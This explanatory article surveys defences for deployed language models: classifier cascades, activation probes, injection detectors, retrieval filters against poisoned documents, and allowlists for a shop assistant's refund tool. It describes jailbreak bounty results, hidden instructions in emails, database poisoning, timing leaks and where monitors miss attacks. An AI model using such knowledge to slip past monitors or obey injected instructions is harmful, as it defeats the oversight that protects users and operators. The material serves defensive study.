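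To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. Participants had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Participants found 13 such attacks on the old pair in 695,000 queries, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000.

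At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four successful attacks, so finding two could easily be luck. The attack times also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four of the 13 attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours by the finders' own estimates. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The two systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

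### Where the money goes in a cascade

Anthropic next put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The first stage judged everything, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The cost per exchange is:

cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second. Counting the second as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, and the lighter first stage accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which used three times less compute by itself.

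Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as with the single exchange classifier. Escalating less traffic could reduce compute only a little further, because the first stage judged all traffic and accounted for so much of the total. A large further reduction required a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Activation probes

As a language model processes each token, every layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It doesn't have to process the text itself because the guarded model has already done so.

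Anthropic's probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the layers at the current token, and W and b are learned in training. The score z is a logit, which converts to a probability through 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means 50%, 3 means 95% and −3 means 5%.

The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size.

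A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong, so Anthropic averages the logits over a window of 16 tokens in training. Suppose one harmless token has a logit of 6, which alone would mean a probability of 99.8%, and the fifteen tokens before it each have a logit of −2. The average is −1.5, or 18%, and the answer continues. A harmful passage should have high logits for many tokens in a row, so its average should stay high too. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing one number instead of sixteen.

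Ordinary typos can cause this kind of spike. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo changes the activations sharply at one token and that the disturbance fades within a handful of tokens. A probe that reads only one position can therefore fail if it lands on the typo, and reading a few tokens later avoids the spike. Averaging over several tokens probably helps for a related reason. In Anthropic's tests, performance was best with a window of around 16 tokens and worse with shorter or longer ones.

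### Teaching a probe when to fire

A second difficulty is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to decide partway through. For example, two answers might both begin "Store the bottles in a cool, dry place", after which one gives cleaning tips and the other gives instructions for a weapon. If training counts the error at every token equally, the shared opening is labelled "harmless" once and "harmful" once, so the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of being harmful, even though it is harmless in both answers.

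Anthropic's solution weights each token's error by how harmful the probe currently rates that position:

loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(label, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

In this formula, z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, σ converts it to a probability, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a probability that differs from the label. The second sum runs over all positions s, which makes the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

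If a probe scores the three positions of a harmful answer at −4, −4 and 3, the penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. A plain average gives a loss of 2.7, which would push the probe to raise its scores on the harmless opening. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the weighted loss is only 0.06. Training therefore changes the probe little, since it has already found the harmful part.

If the same three scores come from a harmless answer, almost all the weight falls on the mistaken 3, and the loss is about 3. Penalizing that one score heavily is right for a system that streams its answers, because one flag is enough to cut the answer off, even if the earlier scores were sensible.

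Anthropic tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose exchanges it had not used to train the classifiers. Averaging and weighting each lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both lowered it most. Using every layer also worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe beat the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The attacks were recorded beforehand, so nobody was adjusting them to get past the probe.

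### Adding the probe to the classifier

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. The exchange classifier then gives its own logit, and the system combines the two:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the exchange would pass with a blocking threshold of 0. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score, and a very high probe score can outweigh a slightly negative classifier score. In a layer where any check can block, an exchange flagged by the probe would be blocked whatever the classifier's score.

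Keeping the probe's score in the final decision is useful only if it adds information that the classifier lacks. The researchers ranked the recorded jailbreak attempts by each detector's score and measured how similar the rankings were. Two text classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the Haiku classifier's. All the detectors were trained on the same kind of data, but the text classifiers processed the text from scratch, while the probe used the guarded model's internal computations.

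The combined scores are more direct evidence about missed attacks than a ranking of all attempts. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than the two text classifiers combined, even though the two text classifiers cost more to run. The researchers chose the best mixing weights on the same attacks they used for the test, which makes every combination look better than it is. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights can't explain much of their lead.

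### The four systems compared

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the four designs as follows. The compute figures cover only the safeguards and are percentages of the compute the old pair uses.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
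| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is plausible, since the probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The final system used roughly a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the compute for serving Claude Opus 4.

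Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The drop is about a third when measured against the company's later version of that design, which refused 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Under either definition, a shop with 10,000 messages a month would have about five refused.

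People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, the only one for which the paper gives total hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and nothing that worked on all eight questions. But if the final system were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, the expected number of vulnerabilities found in 198,000 queries would still be just one or two. The results support the claim that the final system is about as robust as those that use more compute, but the counts are too small to show that it is more robust.

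No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage cascade. However, a footnote reports that expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that works. The paper doesn't report whether outside experts found any for the final system.

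The researchers also found in testing that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as jailbreaks. Such a bug can disable both stages at once, however different their errors are.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also uses probes in production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes classify only the input and read a single layer in the middle of the model.

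The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and when a simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, a short harmful request barely changes the average. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 score −2, the average is −2.00 to two decimal places. The averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88%.

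The design that the researchers selected for further tests takes weighted averages of token scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Using the maximum risks flagging harmless prompts, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains nearly 900,000 windows and a false alarm in any of them is enough to flag it. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times more expensive.

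Google's cascade gives the probe more authority than Anthropic's does. It uses two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

- If the score is at or below t₁, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above t₂, the probe flags the prompt without consulting anything else.
- If the score falls between them, a language model with a written detection prompt decides.

Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error score than using either the probe or Flash alone. The score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A setting that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash still did better than Flash alone. The difference in cost is clear, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain.

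The results by attack type show why a cascade like this can't remove most of the misses. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, compared with 9% of short, direct attacks. Both detectors did badly on the same two categories, which is how correlated errors arise, though these figures don't show how often both missed the same prompt. They differed more usefully on a set of known jailbreaks, where the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

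### Long sessions and smaller labels

An agent may work for hours in one session, which gives a check many chances to raise a false alarm. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of messages, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 4.9% of harmless fifty-message sessions.

For this reason, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Their probe, trained for the company's own model, Beam, has about 350,000 parameters. It updates a running summary at each token, so its score can reflect what happened much earlier in the session.

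They also changed the labels from one per exchange to one per piece of a session, such as a single request or action. A language model divided the sessions and labelled the pieces. They then trained the probe with a version of Anthropic's weighted loss inside each piece. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained this way scored about 0.90 at picking out harmful requests. Matching probes trained on one label per session scored about 0.64, even though they were slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm. An operator that only wants to review bad sessions afterwards could use either kind of label, but stopping a particular action requires the finer ones.

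With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The gap nearly disappears for whole sessions, where the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe was also trained on labels made by the same process as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe raised a false alarm in 0.56%, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole. The probe's clearest advantage is that it can locate harm while the agent is still working, using little enough compute to run on every token.

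In practice, the probe does add some overhead. When it shared a graphics processor with the model and 64 people were using the system, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but added the cost of that processor.

Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one used on the company's internal use of its own models to catch misbehaving agents rather than misbehaving users. Activation probes form the bottom layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people.

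### Choosing checks that fail differently

The shop can copy the cascade by running a small text classifier on every message and sending the doubtful ones to a large model. It can't copy the probe, because a probe needs the guarded model's activations, which companies that rent out models usually don't provide. A probe also works only with the model it was built for.

Developers can also choose checks that rely on different information. A second text classifier from another vendor has probably learned from similar examples and may misread the same veiled threat. Code that compares the order number with the customer's account doesn't process the wording, so a phrase that misleads the classifier doesn't affect it. The code can't detect threats, but combining it with a classifier works better against fraudulent refunds than using two classifiers.

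Before adding a second check, the shop can measure how often both checks miss the same attacks. It could run 200 known attacks through both and count the ones each misses and the ones both miss. If each misses 20, independent errors would leave about 2 that both miss. If both miss the same 10, the second check stops only half of what the first lets through, even though its overall miss rate is 10%.

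## Retrieval filters: which documents may reach the model

Classifiers and probes check what a customer asks and how the model responds. The shop's assistant also reads documents that neither the customer nor the model wrote, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts the question and every text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores each text by how closely its embedding matches the question's. It then puts the highest-scoring texts, often five or ten, into the model's prompt along with the question. If a customer asks how long they have to return a kettle, the retriever might find the returns policy, a supplier's product sheet, two reviews and an old email.

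A retrieval filter controls which documents may enter the model's prompt. A high retrieval score shows only that a text is close in subject to the question. Another customer's complaint, a false review, or an email with a hidden instruction can all score highly. Builders can filter documents by access rights, source, signs of injected instructions, or how well they agree with each other.

### Access rights

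An access filter checks the logged-in customer's identity against each document's stored permissions and removes any document the customer may not read. If each order note includes a customer number, ordinary code can do this exactly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three designs:

- **Metadata filtering** stores permissions with each passage and applies them during the search. It works well for simple rules, but a change of policy can mean relabelling every passage.
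- **Namespace separation** keeps restricted material in its own index, which other users' searches never reach. Documents that several groups need must then exist in several copies.
- **Post-retrieval filtering** searches everything and afterwards drops what the user may not read. It is the easiest to build, but the database has already released the forbidden passage, and a single faulty filter would let it through to the model.

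According to the book, post-retrieval filtering is not enough on its own. In its example, an insurance company uses metadata filtering, adds a post-retrieval filter as a second safeguard, and keeps the most restricted files in a separate namespace.

Filtering after the search can also make answers worse. If the retriever returns five passages and four belong to other customers, the model receives only one, even if the next four in the ranking were permitted and useful. Filtering before the search would have given the model five permitted passages.

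Information can leak even when a post-retrieval filter removes everything it should. Text-search engines score a document partly by how rare the search word is across the whole collection. If the collection includes hidden documents, the scores of a user's own documents reveal something about other people's. Response times can also leak information, because a database may take slightly longer when it finds matching records and then discards them. Espiritu and Cash showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) that a legitimate user who can run many searches could use such differences to reconstruct hidden records or approximate hidden text.

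Closing the timing leak in the PostgreSQL database took two changes. The permission was built into the index, so that a search never touches another group's records, and the access rule was rewritten so that the database could use this index. Together, the changes reduced the accuracy of a timing test for hidden records from 100% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, but with only one of them it stayed at 100%. The fix works only for permissions that an index can express, such as "records from this clinic".

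Espiritu and Cash tested conventional databases and text search, not search by embeddings, so their figures don't apply directly to most RAG systems. The shop's customers also see less than a user who queries the database directly, as long as the assistant never displays relevance scores. But filtering before the search has little downside for the shop, because its main rule is a match on the customer number.

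Access filters become much less reliable when a model has to infer the permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for a system that uses a language model to help enforce employees' roles, and notes that the system is not yet ready to deploy. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a confidentiality filter whose recall (the share of restricted cases it caught) fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. A filter that matches on a customer number avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

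A permitted document can still contain a restricted detail, such as the wholesale price on a product sheet. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes filters that check permissions again after the search and strip such details before the text reaches the model.

Passing the access filter doesn't make a document trustworthy. Suppose customer 771 forwards an email from the courier that contains a hidden instruction to refund $400. The filter correctly passes the email because customers may read their own email. It also passes a public product sheet on which the supplier has wrongly promised a lifetime guarantee.

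### Source and provenance lists

A source filter checks each document's recorded source and removes documents whose source is not on an approved list. For questions about refund rules, a shop might admit only pages from its policy wiki and exclude reviews, supplier sheets and emails.

The record of a document's source has to come from the system that stored the document, since an attacker can write "Official returns policy" at the top of a hostile one. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) assume that an attacker controls all of a document's text and everything it states about itself. Their filter therefore ignores those statements and relies on a source identifier attached when the document enters the database.

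Some systems adjust a document's rank based on its source instead of excluding the document. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) cites RAGRank, which includes the source's authority in the retrieval score. This keeps more documents available, but a doubtful one can still reach the model if no better document matches the question.

Any document from an approved source gets through, even if it contains mistakes. An old wiki page that gives a 60-day returns period would pass, although the shop has since changed it to 30 days. An employee could also add a false page deliberately, a risk that Zou and colleagues raise for private company databases. For public sources, they cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly leave "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance" out of scope.

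The shop can't exclude customers' emails altogether, because they contain the complaints. It can search the wiki for refund rules and the correspondence for facts about the order, then label the results by source. But the model still reads both in the same prompt, so the labels alone won't stop it from following an instruction in an email. A source list also controls only which documents reach the model, so limits on where the assistant may send data need a separate list.

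### Detectors of injected instructions

An injection detector is a small classifier that scores each document or tool result before the model reads it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the application drops the text or stops the task and alerts a person. The detector looks for instructions, so a false statement such as "Kettles have a 365-day returns period" will normally pass.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) notes that ordinary writing can contain the same trigger words as an attack. A customer might write "Please ignore my previous email, the kettle works now", which is close to a classic injection.

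A detector needs a low false positive rate because injections are rare, an argument that *PIDS-Bench* (2026) recounts from earlier research. Suppose the assistant reads 100,000 documents, 100 of which contain injections. A detector that catches 82% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents will raise 82 correct alarms and 999 false ones. False alarms also add up over a task that involves several documents or a long session.

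Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents read, using tasks from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack. The resulting 339 AgentDojo outputs and 1,533 τ-bench outputs were therefore all harmless, and any flag was a false alarm.

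Liu planted attacks and reran the same calls to test detection. In τ-bench, Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. BIPIA, a third benchmark, supplied attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. The table gives results for six of the detectors. "Flagged" and "tasks stopped" use each detector's default threshold, and "caught" uses a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of that benchmark's harmless items.

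| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Injections caught, AgentDojo / τ-bench / BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% / 10.1% / 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% / 52.7% / 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 17.5% / 67.7% | 72.2% / 15.2% / 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% / 10.4% |
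| Wolf Defender | 0.9% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 90.8% / 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% / 100.0% / 37.7% |

The worst detector, JasperLS, flagged 93% of the harmless τ-bench outputs. Many false alarms were not caused by suspicious wording. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update. Tests on ordinary prose didn't reveal the problem, since ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages.

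PIGuard's training data explains its high score on BIPIA. The data included 1,116 examples from that benchmark, although not the attacks used in the test. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't, so training on the attack text didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs's training data included documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets searched.

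Liu gave two general models, with seven and eight billion parameters, the user's request along with the tool output, which could help them spot an unrelated instruction. They caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small detectors. Adding the request to the input of Sheltron, a small detector that can accept it, raised its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers don't document that use, and it may never have been trained on such inputs.

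The best results are probably optimistic. Liu set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless text used in the test, and the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who adapted to the detector would lower the detection rates. False alarms don't depend on an attacker, and the ranking of detectors by false alarms was fairly consistent across the two agent benchmarks. The shop can therefore learn a lot about false alarms with little effort by replaying a few hundred of its own harmless tool calls before it buys a detector.

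Adversa AI (2026) reported in August that scanning text on arrival also misses instructions that become readable only once the model processes them.

### Limiting the influence of one document

False documents need a different defence because they may contain no instruction to detect. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested an attacker who chose a question and a false answer but could not read the database or query the retriever or the language model. Planting five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million made the system give the false answer to 97% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An attacker could also choose questions in advance for a shop, because customers ask predictable ones, such as how long they have to return something.

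If several documents cover the same question, a filter can limit how much any one of them matters. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, does this by keeping documents apart. Suppose the retriever finds ten documents about the returns period. Six give 30 days, three are irrelevant, and an attacker has planted one that gives 365 days. One version of RobustRAG would proceed as follows:

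1. The model answers the question ten times, using one document each time. For the irrelevant documents, it answers "I don't know", and the system discards those answers.
2. Code extracts the keywords from the seven remaining answers and counts how many answers contain each one. "30" appears in six and "365" in one.
3. Code drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold, which in the researchers' settings for short answers is 20% of the remaining answers or 3, whichever is lower. Here that is 1.4, so "365" goes.
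4. The model writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without the documents.

A planted document can contain anything, but it can add at most one to the count of any keyword. This lets the researchers work out every set of keywords an attacker with one document could produce, generate an answer from each set, and check the worst one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, 38% of answers were certain to stay correct even if one document in ten was planted, whatever it contained. Accuracy without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for an undefended system. When the researchers ran real attacks, the defence cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

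The protection depends on how many documents give each answer. If the attacker plants two documents and only two others are irrelevant, eight answers remain, the threshold is 1.6, and "365" passes with a count of 2. The model then receives both numbers. Xiang and colleagues state that the problem is solvable only when useful documents outnumber malicious ones. A retriever that returns five documents might return all five of an attacker's texts, and voting could not then recover the true answer. The shop could count one vote per source instead of one per document, but this helps only if an attacker can't easily create new sources.

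Keywords also lose a lot of information, which hurts longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model identifies pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system then selects the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of documents the search engine ranked higher. If three documents support 30 days and two support 365, it passes the three to the model.

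RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both did well on short questions in tests with ten documents and GPT-4o-mini. On RealtimeQA, an injection in the top-ranked document cut the undefended system's accuracy from 77% to 49%, but accuracy under the same attack was 68% with RobustRAG and 70% with ReliabilityRAG. The two defences differed more on short biographies, which another model scored out of 100. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 and RobustRAG 61, compared with 81 for the undefended system. An attack in the lowest-ranked document reduced the undefended system's score to 10 but barely affected either defence. As the share of corrupted documents rose to 40%, RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster than ReliabilityRAG's.

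The two groups disagree about whether rank is evidence of reliability. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where companies have spent two decades making high positions hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can influence it. Their caution seems right for the shop. Its retriever ranks documents by similarity to the question, which a document's writer can easily increase.

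Later tests are less favourable to these defences. Kumar and Sahaym built their own version of the contradiction method and found that it removed 42% of clean documents across four collections. This may do little harm when many documents repeat the same fact, which would explain why ReliabilityRAG's answers remained accurate. The risk is greater for a shop, because the rule that opened kettles can't be returned may appear on only one page, and that page will seem to contradict the general policy.

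*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage, an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword vote removed the false answer from 15 responses and introduced it into 15 others. TrustRAG, which filters suspicious documents and has the model resolve conflicts, removed it from 20 and introduced it into 20 others.

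These counts include any response that mentions the false answer, even to reject it. When the researchers read the 40 responses that changed with TrustRAG, they confirmed 16 of the cases where it had apparently removed the false answer, but only 6 of those where it had apparently introduced it. A model that judged whether each response endorsed the false answer found 11 endorsements with TrustRAG and 35 with no defence. TrustRAG therefore helped considerably, although counting mentions showed no net benefit.

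The keyword vote did better on Natural Questions, where it cut endorsements from 42 to 20. One likely reason is that many HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and a model that reads one passage at a time can't combine them.

Dahal and Xiong also tried telling the model in the prompt to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With this instruction, endorsements of the false answer rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. They separately tested a detector based on retrieval scores, which stopped 59 of 60 false answers when one of the five passages was poisoned, but none when all five were.

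Published success rates for these defences require particular care to interpret. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations and found that 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use. At least eight used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, as in the original PoisonedRAG tests, which makes the passages easier for a filter to detect. When the reviewers deleted the question from those passages, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the miss rate of one published filter, RAGuard, rose from 19% to 76%.

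Answering from each document separately also multiplies the number of model calls. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) avoids this by changing the model's attention mechanism so that it processes all the documents together but can't relate one to another. The shop can't make that change to a rented model, but it can use the keyword vote or the contradiction method, which need only the model's written answers.

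### Whether a guardrail should see the documents

Harmless documents can also interfere with the other checks. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested this on Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and on two sizes of gpt-oss, the general OpenAI models from which the company built gpt-oss-safeguard. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and attached five related passages from Wikipedia to each. Every guardrail judged each query twice, once alone and once with the passages. The passages were harmless and the query was the same, so the verdict should not have changed. The researchers measured how often it did:

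flip rate = changed verdicts / all cases

When documents were attached to the query, the guardrails used as input checks changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from about 3% to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of these changes were from right to wrong, meaning the guardrail recognised a harmful query on its own but passed it with the documents attached. The share of harmful queries missed rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

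To test output checks, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the queries. The guardrails judged each answer with and without the passages in the accompanying query, and changed 8.4% of their verdicts on average. The answers had no ground-truth labels, so the researchers read 150 of the changed cases and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. The sample is small, and the share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4.

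A single passage produced most of the effect, and further passages added little for most guardrails, so the amount of text doesn't seem to be the main cause. Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts, sometimes more often than relevant ones.

Another test suggests that the documents push verdicts towards "safe". The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The input checks changed about 14% of their verdicts. A third of these changes were from right to wrong, but most corrected a false alarm. The effect resembles raising a classifier's blocking threshold. If that is what happens, lowering the threshold for messages with documents attached might recover some of the loss, but She and colleagues did not test this.

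Two other remedies were tested. Having gpt-oss-120B reason at greater length lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, and the smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. A prompt telling the guardrail to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for three of the five input checks and all five output checks. However, for four of the input checks, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong.

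The study covers five guardrails and one collection of documents, and its flip rates would differ for a shop's policy pages. It still gives a good reason not to send documents to a guardrail by default. A developer can do this accidentally by placing the input check just before the model call, after the application has combined the customer's message with the search results. Running the check before the search avoids this and saves computation.

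Other checks do need the documents. An injection detector has to read each one, and a factual-support check has to compare the answer with its sources. The shop can give each check only the text it requires, so a classifier that looks for threats would get the customer's message, and an exchange classifier would get the request and the reply.

An input classifier that doesn't see the documents can't detect a danger that comes from them. "Please do what the courier's email asks" is harmless alone, but the email might ask for a $400 refund. The study by She and colleagues suggests that including the email may make the classifier less reliable on other requests. The study deliberately excluded cases like this one by using documents that didn't change whether the query was safe. The shop would do better to let the message through and leave the refund to the tool-call check.

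## Allowlists: tools, commands and destinations

The check on a refund can be ordinary code with an allowlist, a list of the only tools, commands, values or destinations that the application accepts. When the guarded model proposes a refund, the code blocks it unless a rule permits it.

An allowlist check compares exact values, so the same call always gets the same result, whereas a classifier may score two wordings of the same threat differently.

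A blocklist, by contrast, forbids only what it lists. The difference matters most in cases nobody anticipated. Suppose a developer gives the assistant a new tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it. With a blocklist, the assistant can immediately issue any amount of credit, and this may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts. An allowlist would block the tool, and staff would soon hear from customers whose credit never arrived. Missing entries are usually easier to discover in an allowlist because they cause false positives, which people tend to report, rather than false negatives.

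Some products combine allowlists and denylists. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has allow, ask and deny rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. If a company denies every command for its cloud provider, an allow rule for one harmless command has no effect. This can be inconvenient, but it prevents a careless allow rule from permitting something the company has forbidden.

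### From whole tools to single recipients

A developer can set an allowlist at several levels, and each leaves something open:

| Level | Example of a rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The assistant may use the refund tool | Refunds of any size |
| Argument | A refund may not exceed $50 | Any number of $50 refunds |
| Shell command | A programming agent may run the project's tests | Whatever code the tests contain |
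| Web domain | The assistant may contact the courier's site | Every function on that site |
| Recipient | Emails may go only to the address on the customer's account | Whatever the email contains |

Allowing or blocking a whole tool is often too coarse, because the tool the user needs may be the one an attacker wants. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a model picks the tools a task requires and removes the others before work starts. This defence ignores arguments, so it either blocks a tool entirely or allows every use of it. With this defence, more attacks succeeded and fewer tasks were completed than with the researchers' own argument-level rules.

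One advantage of removing a tool is that nothing prompts the model to call it. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool hides it from the model. A rule that covers only certain uses leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

Rules about domains work best when enforced at the network level. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that runs commands in isolation and sends their traffic through an external proxy, which connects only to approved domains. Anthropic says this restriction covers every program that a command starts. Rules on tool calls don't cover "the processes they start", according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

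### The refund, rule by rule

Customer 771 asks for $40 back on order 5518, and the model proposes the refund. Before the payment service receives the call, the shop's code checks four things:

1. The refund tool is on this assistant's list.
2. Order 5518 belongs to the logged-in customer.
3. The amount is within the limit.
4. The money will go to the card that paid for the order.

For the third rule, a flat cap of $50 is not enough. A confused model could refund the same kettle five times, and each call would pass. The limit should therefore depend on the order's history:

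amount ≤ min($50, price paid − refunds already made)

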